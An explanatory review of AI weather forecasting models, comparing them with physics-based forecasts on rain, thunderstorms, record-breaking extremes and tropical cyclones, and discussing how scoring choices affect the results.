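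Over the whole of 2024, a version trained on data up to the end of 2023 was roughly 5 percent better than WeatherNext 2 in the upper air, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. Weather forecasting has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, and this gain came little more than a year after Google published WeatherNext 2. Google reports that WeatherNext 2 is about 10 to 20 percent better than GenCast.

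Part of the improvement comes from fresher data. Global analyses appear only every six hours and reach users several hours late. WeatherNext 3 also uses images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and deliver new pictures within about an hour. Suppose someone at 16:00 wants a forecast for 18:00. The newest hourly forecast started from conditions at 09:00, nine hours before 18:00. If forecasts started only every six hours, the newest would have started from conditions at 06:00, twelve hours before. In tests on rainfall, the hourly forecasts gained two to three hours of lead time.

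WeatherNext 3 was also trained directly on weather-station readings, and it can predict temperature and humidity at any location from its height and surroundings. Rasp and colleagues withheld 5 percent of the land stations from training and tested the model on the airport stations in that group. At short lead times, its temperature error, measured by CRPS, was up to 40 percent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and up to 30 percent lower than WeatherNext 2's.

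That 40 percent probably overstates the benefit to the public. The test adjusted the ECMWF forecast for differences in height but did not apply the fuller statistical correction that weather services use, and the Debrecen wind results show how much such a correction can change. A comparison with corrected ECMWF forecasts would be fairer. WeatherNext 3 does have the practical advantage of needing no separate correction step and working in places without a station.

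In the station forecasts, an individual ensemble member can still be too warm or too cold over the whole globe, and this bias changes abruptly every six hours. Averages and probabilities across the ensemble mostly hide the jumps, but someone who uses a single member to plan, for example, an hour-by-hour heating schedule would see them.

Good global forecasts have also become much cheaper to make. Choi and Hong trained Astra for about a tenth of what GenCast cost and matched its accuracy on 2020 weather. A 50-member, 15-day forecast from Astra takes 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Astra's average CRPS was 7.1 percent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but the test used past weather, so it doesn't show how Astra would perform as a live service.

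### Rain

Rain is harder to score than temperature because no instrument measures it well everywhere. Gauges are accurate but cover tiny areas, ground radar exists mainly in richer countries, and satellites estimate rain indirectly. Rainfall in a weather analysis usually comes from a short forecast by a physics-based model. The improvements reported for WeatherNext 3 over WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble depend heavily on which rainfall data are treated as the truth.

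| Source of the "true" rainfall | Area covered | Largest reduction in CRPS at early lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite estimates (IMERG) | Global | 60% |
| Ground radar, adjusted with gauges | Mainland United States | 30% |
| Rain gauges | Scattered points | 10% |

WeatherNext 3 was trained partly to predict IMERG, a NASA satellite product, so IMERG is not an independent test of the model. The model produces two rain forecasts, one trained to match IMERG and the other to match a new estimate based on satellite radar. The first did better than the second against IMERG but worse against ground radar. Some of the model's apparent skill therefore comes from reproducing errors in its training data.

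Laxmi is an AI model fine-tuned on IMERG. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026), it beat both the operational AIFS ensemble and the IFS on 24-hour rainfall in 2024, and its probabilities were better calibrated. But the test also used IMERG as the truth. Testing against ground radar or gauges would show how much of the lead remains.

This evidence is weakest for heavy rain. The WeatherNext 3 tests at different rain rates stop at 4 millimetres in six hours, an ordinary wet spell, because heavier falls are too rare to score reliably. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) covers heavier rain from atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the winter rain to places such as California. GraphCast and the AIFS placed the rain better than the GFS and GEFS, and kept its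 pattern better up to day 10. The amounts were less reliable. The AI models forecast too much moderate-to-heavy rain and, at longer lead times, too little of the heaviest, while the physics-based models became increasingly too dry.

In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Both ECMWF ensembles gave early signs that an extreme event was possible, but forecast too little rain. Lang and Magnusson report that the AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, underestimated the rainfall more, probably in part because of its coarser grid.

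### Thunderstorms and kilometre-scale forecasts

A thunderstorm may be only 10 kilometres across, so it can fit between the points of a 30-kilometre grid. A global AI model can predict that the air over Kansas will favour storms tomorrow afternoon, but not which town will get one. Weather services use regional models for that. NOAA's physics-based High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) covers the mainland United States on a 3-kilometre grid and starts a new forecast every hour, reaching up to 48 hours ahead.

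*Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (Smith, Pope and colleagues, 2026) describes Nested-EAGLE, an AI model from NOAA researchers that has a 6-kilometre grid over the mainland United States inside a global grid of about 28 kilometres. It learned from HRRR data inside the fine area and from GFS data elsewhere. Measured against a year of US observations, its forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground had lower errors than both the GFS and the HRRR. Its temperature forecast for about four days ahead was as accurate as the GFS forecast for the next day.

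That lead comes mostly from the training data. The HRRR's estimate of the current temperature near the ground has 48 percent less error than the GFS's, because the HRRR uses more US stations, a finer grid and hourly updates. To test whether Nested-EAGLE needed HRRR data to start each forecast, Smith and colleagues gave it only the GFS analysis. Within about 30 hours, its errors were nearly the same as with HRRR data. The network had learned to correct the GFS near the ground, much as a statistical correction does. Higher up, and over Europe, the network was about as good as the GFS for most quantities.

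Rain was a different story. To judge it, Smith and colleagues used the fractions skill score, which doesn't require rain to fall in exactly the right grid cell. It compares the share of cells above some amount of rain in each neighbourhood, in the forecast ($P_f$) and in the observations ($P_o$), and adds up over all neighbourhoods:

$$\text{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum(P_f-P_o)^2}{\sum P_f^2+\sum P_o^2}$$

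If 4 of the 16 cells in a neighbourhood received more than 10 millimetres of rain, $P_o$ is 0.25. A forecast that puts that much rain in 4 other cells of the same neighbourhood scores a perfect 1. A forecast that puts it in only 2 cells scores 0.8. A blurred forecast with 8 millimetres everywhere scores 0, because none of its cells exceed 10 millimetres.

On this measure, the HRRR beat Nested-EAGLE at every threshold above about 2 millimetres in six hours. Training on squared error had blurred the AI model's rain, as it blurs storms in other models. Smith and colleagues also compared the wettest few percent of each model's own map with the wettest few percent observed, which tests the location of the rain and ignores its amount. On this test, the HRRR and Nested-EAGLE were level at 6 hours, but beyond that Nested-EAGLE was best and the HRRR fell below even the GFS. A forecaster could therefore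 use the AI model to judge where rain will fall tomorrow and the HRRR to judge how heavy it will be.

NOAA says HRRRCast, its AI ensemble trained on four years of HRRR analyses, estimates forecast uncertainty at scales fine enough to represent individual thunderstorms, but its description gives no accuracy scores. In Norway, the Bris model uses a 2.5-kilometre grid over Scandinavia inside a coarser global one. Smith and colleagues report that it has state-of-the-art skill up to two and a half days ahead and needs a fraction of the computing used by the Norwegian weather service's physics-based ensemble. Both systems depend on regional physics-based models for their training data, and few parts of the world have such detailed archives.

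### Two to six weeks ahead

AI models also lose their advantage beyond the usual two-week range, where they are worse than physics-based ones, according to Winn (2026) in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead, so forecasters try to say whether a period will be warmer or wetter than usual.

The best result for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, published in *Nature* in October 2026, uses machine learning to correct an existing forecast model. The correction doubled a leading model's accuracy at this range and won an international forecasting competition. The researchers, from MIT, Microsoft, ECMWF and several universities, report that theirs are the first forecasts at this range to beat climatological averages.

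## Do AI models hold up when weather breaks records?

Record-breaking weather is a hard test for AI models trained on past weather because it can require them to predict conditions outside the range of their training data, which neural networks often do badly. The equations in a physics-based model apply at 45°C just as they do at 35°C, although its simplified formulas for clouds and other small processes may work less well in extreme conditions.

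AI models have less trouble with extremes that are rare but appear in their training data than with record-breaking ones. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. AI models mostly outperformed physics-based models on hot and cold extremes, though by less than on average weather, and the results for heavy rain were mixed. The few studies of record-breaking events favoured physics-based models.

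### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits as a record, so an unusually mild January afternoon could be a heat record without endangering anyone.

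In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures compared that year. There were far fewer independent events than these totals suggest, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells for days.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run of the IFS. Across all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three beat it on wind. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had a lower RMSE than the AI models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after day 5.

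The result held in 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when the researchers kept only the largest record per month in each cell. HRES also beat an operational version of GraphCast, even though that version's fine-tuning data included the test year 2020.

The AI forecasts were usually too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had "an implicit (soft) cap at a certain local value". HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also forecast too few records, and they tended to miss the same ones as each other.

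Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and they expect AI ensembles to share it because they learn from the same data. Fischer called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). But the three AI models in the study date from 2022 and 2023, and each gives a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

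### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell rewards forecasters who predict records too often. Suppose a town's heat record is 38 degrees. Over 100 days with the same weather pattern, the temperature reaches 34 on 90 days and 40 on the other ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which days will be hot. One forecaster predicts the average, 34.6, every day, and another always predicts 40. On the ten record days, the second forecaster is exactly right and the first is 5.4 degrees too low. Over all 100 days, the first has an RMSE of 1.8 degrees and the second 5.7.

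Testing forecasts only on records that occurred can reward a model that predicts too many, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. False alarms lower precision. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than the AI models.

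They also compared the forecasts in only those cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was still more accurate. This check doesn't reward false alarms, but it leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict, so it can't measure the AI models' most serious fault, which is missing records.

The growing errors are weaker evidence of a cap than they seem. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate days chosen for being extreme, and that the shortfall tends to grow as the days get more extreme. Suppose five of the town's ten record days had reached 39 and the other five 41. The average over all 100 days is still 34.6. The careful forecaster, who predicts that average, is on average 5.4 degrees too low on the ten record days and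 6.4 too low on the hottest five, even though the forecast has no cap.

Training pushed the AI models in the test towards the average outcome (GraphCast) or the median (Pangu-Weather and FuXi), whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this difference makes the comparison unfair and explains why HRES has a lower error on records.

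Blurring can explain why AI models underestimate records and forecast too few of them, but it can't by itself explain why HRES had a lower RMSE than GraphCast. If a single run gave 34 degrees nine times in ten and 40 otherwise, at random, its RMSE on the original ten record days would be 5.7, slightly worse than the careful forecaster's 5.4. So either HRES was better at anticipating the records or the scoring favoured it.

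### HRES scored against its own analyses

The scoring favoured HRES on temperature. Following the usual practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against the analyses it starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against both datasets. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts on the same set of records, taken from ERA5.

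| Model | Heat records, against ERA5 | Heat records, against HRES analyses | Wind records, against ERA5 | Wind records, against HRES analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

HRES beats AI models on heat records when it is scored against its own analyses but loses to them when it is scored against ERA5, and the same is true for cold records. The best remaining evidence for HRES on temperature is that it beat the operational GraphCast, but that model was both fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses and scored against them. Van Velthoven and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the operational GraphCast.

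The wind result is firmer, because HRES had the lower error on wind records whichever dataset was used as the truth. GraphCast and FuXi also predicted fewer wind records at longer lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. ERA5 contains 2,676 wind records on this grid for 2020. HRES's ten-day forecasts contained 4,681, and FuXi's contained 38.

### AI ensembles and the records of 2022

An ensemble can forecast a 10 percent chance of a record. Scoring that probability every day, whether or not a record occurs, avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Two groups tested AI ensembles this way in October 2026.

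Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, on temperatures over land in 2022. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 percent better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent better. A statistical correction improved the ECMWF ensemble's score by only 14 percent.

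Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every ECMWF member had predicted even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share of missed records to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred.

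The AI ensembles' lead also depended on which data the forecasts were checked against. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, that lead mostly disappeared, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Universal Time, which is night over most land. They therefore turned to observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10 percent better than the ECMWF ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 percent better at 84 hours. Both AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records entirely, while ECMWF's missed 62 to 63 percent.

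Wessel and colleagues' test doesn't cleanly measure extrapolation, because they counted any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record. WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may already have included some of those temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the baseline to 2021 and tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind. They used a version of CRPS that raises every forecast and observation below the old record to the record before scoring. If the record is 40 degrees and the day reaches 38, a forecast of 36 counts as perfect, while a forecast of 42 counts as 2 degrees off.

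At two days ahead, all four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on this measure, by 18 to 34 percent for heat records and 34 to 41 percent for cold records. At ten days, the lead on heat shrank to 2 to 10 percent. Three of the four also did better on wind at two days, by 16 to 19 percent, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 percent worse than ECMWF's. These scores use ERA5 as the truth. When scored against ECMWF's analyses instead, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than ECMWF's on heat near the old record.

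The AI ensembles' lead on heat widened to between 55 and 62 percent when Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at temperatures that exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations of the monthly maximum. There were only 28 such records, counting each grid cell and time separately, and the lead came largely from avoiding false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. On the 28 records themselves, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18 percent worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble.

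Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but some of ECMWF's extra false alarms may come from using ERA5 to set the limits, because the newer IFS has a slightly different climate. The cold result is more convincing. On records at least as far below the old minimum, WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for ECMWF's ensemble.

These studies contradict Zhang and colleagues' expectation that AI ensembles would do worse than physics-based forecasts in record-breaking weather, at least for temperature. Both studies cover only 2022, and neither includes rain, the AIFS ensemble or WeatherNext 3. ECMWF has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near the storms than over the whole globe.

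### Training a model without the strongest storms

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data. The United Kingdom first recorded 40°C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains many such days in Spain, and a network that uses the same parameters everywhere could have learned from them. To test extrapolation properly, researchers have to remove the strongest events from the training data for every region.

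In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that gives single forecasts, after deleting every training example in which air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

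In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions showed its central pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 5 storm in ERA5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed the hurricane weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Results were similar for the other Category 5 storms.

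The version trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on ordinary weather and on the storms' paths, so standard scores would not have revealed that it could not forecast a Category 5 storm.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the models recovered some skill in that basin. They predicted that storms would intensify, with many forecasts reaching pressures well below 970 hectopascals. But deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in all the training data, did not help the models forecast tropical storms. Those systems get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, so the relationship between pressure and wind is different.

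*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. The generator still produced storms more extreme than any in its training data. However, the researchers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one from the state of the atmosphere.

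### The Dubai rain of April 2024

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that 144 millimetres of rain fell at Dubai Airport on 16 April 2024, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100-kilometre square around the city reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for that area in the training data.

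Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast and the AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres of rain five days before Dubai's record-breaking storm. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 millimetres. FuXi had the right timing but predicted only about 25 millimetres at five days. The Dubai forecasts show that some AI models can predict rain far beyond a local record, but not that AI was better, because ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

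The models could have forecast Dubai's heavy rain by extrapolating from weaker storms nearby or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had produced as much rain. To separate the two explanations, the researchers capped the rain in those storms at 30 millimetres in 12 hours, left the Dubai data alone and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data. Its Dubai forecast fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still placed the weather system correctly and its scores for other variables barely changed.

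This supports translocation, but besides removing examples, the experiment taught GraphCast a false rule that storms of this kind never bring more than about 30 millimetres. A model that had simply never seen the heavier storms might have predicted more. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without them would be a cleaner test, but the researchers judged it too expensive.

These models can forecast too little rain even when the amount is within the range of their training data. GraphCast had trained on storms of this type with up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours, but for five later storms that brought 90 to 100 millimetres, its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60. Some of this shortfall comes from blurring. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 millimetres five days ahead to 44, above the local record, one day ahead, so the model could produce such rain when the storm's position was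 more certain. An ensemble trained to keep storms sharp might do better.

Sharper forecasts would not help with a storm stronger than any in the training data from anywhere in the world. Sun's and Zhang's groups both suggest simulating such events with physics-based models and adding the simulations to the training data. The AI model could then learn about weather that no one has observed, but the accuracy of its forecasts of that weather would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

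## How well do AI models forecast tropical cyclones?

In 2025 and 2026, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) better than the US National Hurricane Center did. That is harder than beating another model, because the center's forecasters can see every model's output, including Google's, before issuing their own forecasts. The evidence on the model's forecasts of storm strength is weaker, and much of it comes from people who worked on the model.

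Meteorologists score two parts of a cyclone forecast separately. The track is the path of the storm's centre, and the intensity is its highest sustained wind speed near the surface.

### Why track and intensity needed different models

Winds over thousands of kilometres steer a cyclone, so a track forecast depends on a good forecast of the global weather. Intensity depends mostly on thunderstorms near the eye, where the strongest winds blow in a ring that may be only a few tens of kilometres across. A physics-based model needs grid points a few kilometres apart to simulate this ring. Halving this spacing quadruples the number of points and usually halves the time step too, so a forecast takes about eight times as much computation. Meteorologists therefore relied on global models for track and on regional models with finer grids for intensity. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that neither kind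 was good at both.

| Model | Kind | Area | Grid spacing | Forecasts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | Physics-based | Globe | 9 km | 51 |
| HAFS, NOAA's hurricane model | Physics-based | North Atlantic and East Pacific | 6 km, with 2 km around the storm | 1 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | AI | Globe | 28 km | 50 in 2025, 1,000 in 2026 |

HAFS has about 200 times as many points per square kilometre near the storm as a 28-kilometre grid, so running it as a large ensemble would take too much computing power. It is also not the best model for forecasting a storm's track. Google's researchers discussed the reasons with Hurricane Center forecasters and listed them in their replies to the referees of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper on WeatherNext Cyclones. HAFS can lose information about the surrounding weather where its grids meet, NOAA tuned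 some of its formulas mainly for intensity, and a single run cannot average out its errors.

The first AI weather models also forecast a storm's track better than its intensity. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that GraphCast forecast tracks better than conventional models for the first five days in both the Atlantic and the Pacific over the 2021 to 2024 seasons. It had a lead of about 12 hours over the GFS, but it made storms too weak. Squared-error training blurred the storms, and the training data already understate their strength because a 30-kilometre grid smooths out the strongest winds.

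One remedy is to correct the intensity after the model has made its forecast. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's version. Such a correction can learn from past storms how far the forecast winds fell short. If a model usually forecasts 70 knots when the real storm has 100, the correction can add 30. It will still make errors when two storms look alike on the coarse grid but differ in strength, unless it also uses other information about the storms and their surroundings.

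### Training on the weather and on storm records together

WeatherNext Cyclones learns intensity directly from records of real storms in IBTrACS, an international archive that gives the position, highest wind, central pressure and size of past cyclones every few hours. Fewer than 5,000 of these storms are suitable for training, which is very few for a network with about 180 million parameters. Its developers therefore also trained it to forecast global weather, using nearly 20 terabytes of data.

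A weather network produces maps, so the developers converted IBTrACS, which is a table, into maps. One map marks each cyclone's position with a smooth hill that has a height of 1 at the storm's centre. The other maps hold the storm's wind speed, pressure and size at points within 120 kilometres of the centre and are blank elsewhere. Twelve numbers describe size, giving how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four directions. The training score excludes the blank areas, so the network learns how strong a storm would be at a given place if there were one. The developers also gave errors in cyclone position, wind and pressure ten times the usual weight, because cyclones cover little of the globe.

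The network forecasts the global weather in six-hour steps and produces the cyclone maps at each step. A separate program finds peaks above 0.3 in these maps, links them across steps into a track, and records the storm's wind and pressure at each position. The network generates different ensemble members by randomly varying its parameters. WeatherNext 2 uses the same functional generative method.

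The network does not feed its cyclone maps into the next step, so predicting a stronger hurricane does not change the weather it forecasts six hours later. A referee argued that the cyclone part is therefore a kind of statistical reading of the large-scale weather, not a simulation of the storm's core, and the developers agreed. The referee also asked why they had not simply added a separate intensity model to a good weather model.

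Two experiments tested whether training WeatherNext Cyclones on storm records improved its forecasts. The training greatly reduced intensity errors compared with running ordinary cyclone-tracking software on the forecast weather maps. It also reduced track errors when the developers ignored the cyclone maps and ran the tracking software on the weather maps alone, so learning about storms had improved the network's forecast of the weather around them. A good separate correction might still do as well, but the one the developers tried on GenCast, based on the relationship between pressure and wind, greatly improved its intensity forecasts without matching those of WeatherNext Cyclones.

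Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open research question why a 28-kilometre grid works so well, and adds that a smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also performs well. One possibility is that the temperature, moisture and winds around a storm largely determine how strong it becomes, so a network can infer the strength of a core that the grid is too coarse to resolve.

### Results for 2023 to 2025

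For each test year, the developers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, so its training data didn't include the storms it had to forecast. Over 2023 and 2024, it forecast track, intensity and the extent of strong winds more than a day further ahead than earlier models could with the same accuracy. Its three-day forecast, for example, was about as good as their two-day forecast. Google DeepMind equates this improvement with roughly a decade of normal progress.

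In each year from 2023 to 2025, the model's three-day track error was about 100 kilometres, well below that of the ECMWF ensemble. Its three-day intensity error was about 11 knots (20 kilometres per hour), well below that of HWRF, an older NOAA hurricane model. HWRF has a long record that shows the trend, but its successor, HAFS, is a fairer comparison. The model also beat HAFS on intensity, by about the same margin for weak storms and major hurricanes.

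Rapid intensification is an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. WeatherNext Cyclones often had fewer false alarms than the leading operational models when it detected the same share of these events. When the developers added it to the blend of models that the Hurricane Center uses to forecast intensity, the blend became more accurate at lead times up to five days.

The comparison favours Google's model in one respect, because it sets the average of 50 ensemble members against a single HAFS run, and averaging lowers the expected error. A referee called this unfair. The developers replied that an ensemble's average is its natural single forecast, and they also published scores for individual members. The comparison is reasonable for a forecaster, because NOAA doesn't have the resources to run a large HAFS ensemble, but it doesn't show that a single run of the AI model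 beats a single HAFS run by the same margin.

The 2025 results are less complete than those for 2023 and 2024. The IBTrACS records for 2025 were still provisional, so the developers tested only Atlantic and East Pacific storms and left the results out of the main text.

### What the referees questioned

The main scores count a case only if every model made a forecast for the storm and the storm really existed. A referee pointed out that a model could therefore score well by skipping difficult storms. For example, if ten tropical depressions form and a model forecasts only the four easiest to predict, the other six drop out of the comparison and the model's average error looks excellent. The referee asked for hit rates, which measure the share of real storms that each model predicted.

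The developers declined because NOAA doesn't run HAFS for every storm, and any storm without a run would count as a miss. They pointed to a test that includes every storm in the archive and penalises both misses and false alarms. It measures relative economic value, which is how much money someone would save by acting on the forecast, compared with acting on a perfect one. WeatherNext Cyclones did better than the ECMWF ensemble on this test.

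This test also shows the benefit of a 1,000-member ensemble. Someone whose protective measures cost a thousandth of the damage they prevent should act whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.1 percent. A 50-member ensemble can't represent a chance between zero and 2 percent, so it is too crude for that person. For such users, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was worth more than a 50-member forecast five days ahead. One 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and 1,000 forecasts take about 20 minutes on 256 chips.

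The developers did not score how well the model predicts cyclone formation. They argue that the archive's dates and places of formation are unreliable and that the economic test covers new storms indirectly. The public benchmark *TCBench*, by Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, does not test formation either. It compares physics-based and AI models, including the AIFS and Pangu-Weather, on forecasts one to five days ahead, and each test gives the model the position and intensity of an existing storm.

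After one referee questioned point-by-point scoring, the developers added tests of area averages and combined quantities, in which WeatherNext Cyclones again beat GenCast. The most telling check used the tracking software, which identifies a cyclone by a low in surface pressure with warm air above it, so it works only if the pressure and temperature maps agree with each other. The software located the storms almost as accurately as the network's own cyclone maps did. Both referees who had raised concerns about the science were largely satisfied, though one said that measuring the links between quantities directly would have been a better test.

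The evidence is thin beyond five days. Google issues forecasts out to 15 days, but the direct comparisons of storms stop at seven days because few cyclones last longer, HAFS stops after five and a half, and the economic test goes to ten. The comparison of how far 34-knot winds extend had 695 cases one day ahead but only 201 at five days, and many came from the same storms. The developers trained the model on forecasts of no more than three days, so its skill in the second week depends on how well it extrapolates in time. Its forecasts of ordinary weather beat the ECMWF ensemble out to 15 days, which is better evidence for its track forecasts than for its intensity forecasts.

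One referee said the paper had made WeatherNext Cyclones sound more self-sufficient than it is. The model starts from ECMWF's analysis, which comes from physics-based data assimilation. In live use, it also depends on fresh measurements of the storm. An analysis for noon arrives too late for the noon forecast, so forecasters take the run that started at 06:00 and adjust it. If that run put the storm at 24.0 degrees north with 90-knot winds at noon, but measurements put it at 24.3 degrees with 95-knot winds, they shift the track north and raise the winds. The Hurricane Center treats late physics-based models the same way, so the adjustment gives the AI model no special advantage.

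### The University at Albany's independent test

People outside the project have also tested the model. One of the *Nature* referees reported independently checking its live forecasts and finding that they gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models did. The largest independent study, published in *Geophysical Research Letters*, began as a graduate class project under Brian Tang at the University at Albany. Tang's group studied 385 cyclones around the world between June 2022 and May 2026, according to *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

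The AI model did better overall than NOAA's official hurricane model at every lead time from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It was at least as reliable as existing tools at forecasting rapid intensification and raised fewer false alarms.

Tang's group also found that the model tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, that its accuracy varied between ocean basins, and that its range of outcomes was too narrow. The developers had reported consistent improvements in every basin for 2023 and 2024. This is compatible with the uneven accuracy, because a model can beat its rivals everywhere and still be less accurate in some places than in others. Storm records are also less reliable outside the areas that US agencies cover, which affects both training and scoring.

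An average forecast will inevitably underestimate peaks somewhat, as it did for the heat records. The ensemble's narrow range is a more serious problem, because a 1,000-member ensemble is meant to reveal unlikely disasters. Suppose the errors in an intensity forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 knots, but the ensemble's spread is only 8. The ensemble's 90 percent range would then contain the real wind speed just 73 percent of the time. About one member in 1,000 would show a storm at least 24 knots stronger than the average forecast, but such a storm would occur about 23 times in 1,000. More members would not fix this, because they would have the same narrow spread.

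### Two hurricane seasons in real time

Google DeepMind (2025) launched Weather Lab, a public site for its cyclone forecasts, in June 2025 in partnership with the Hurricane Center. Charts of that season's scores usually label DeepMind's model GDMI. GDMI is the Hurricane Center's adjusted version of the model's output, according to Hugging Face's developer page *WeatherNext Cyclones*.

Three storms reached Category 5 in the 2025 Atlantic season, and hard-to-predict rapid intensification hurt the Hurricane Center's official intensity forecasts. Its official track forecasts still beat their 2020 to 2024 average at every lead time, according to a summary of the center's own review by CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google's model had the best track forecasts of the season, ahead of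 the official forecast and of HCCA, a blend that corrects each model's recent biases. Google's model also beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times. Google DeepMind says that the model helped the Hurricane Center forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October.

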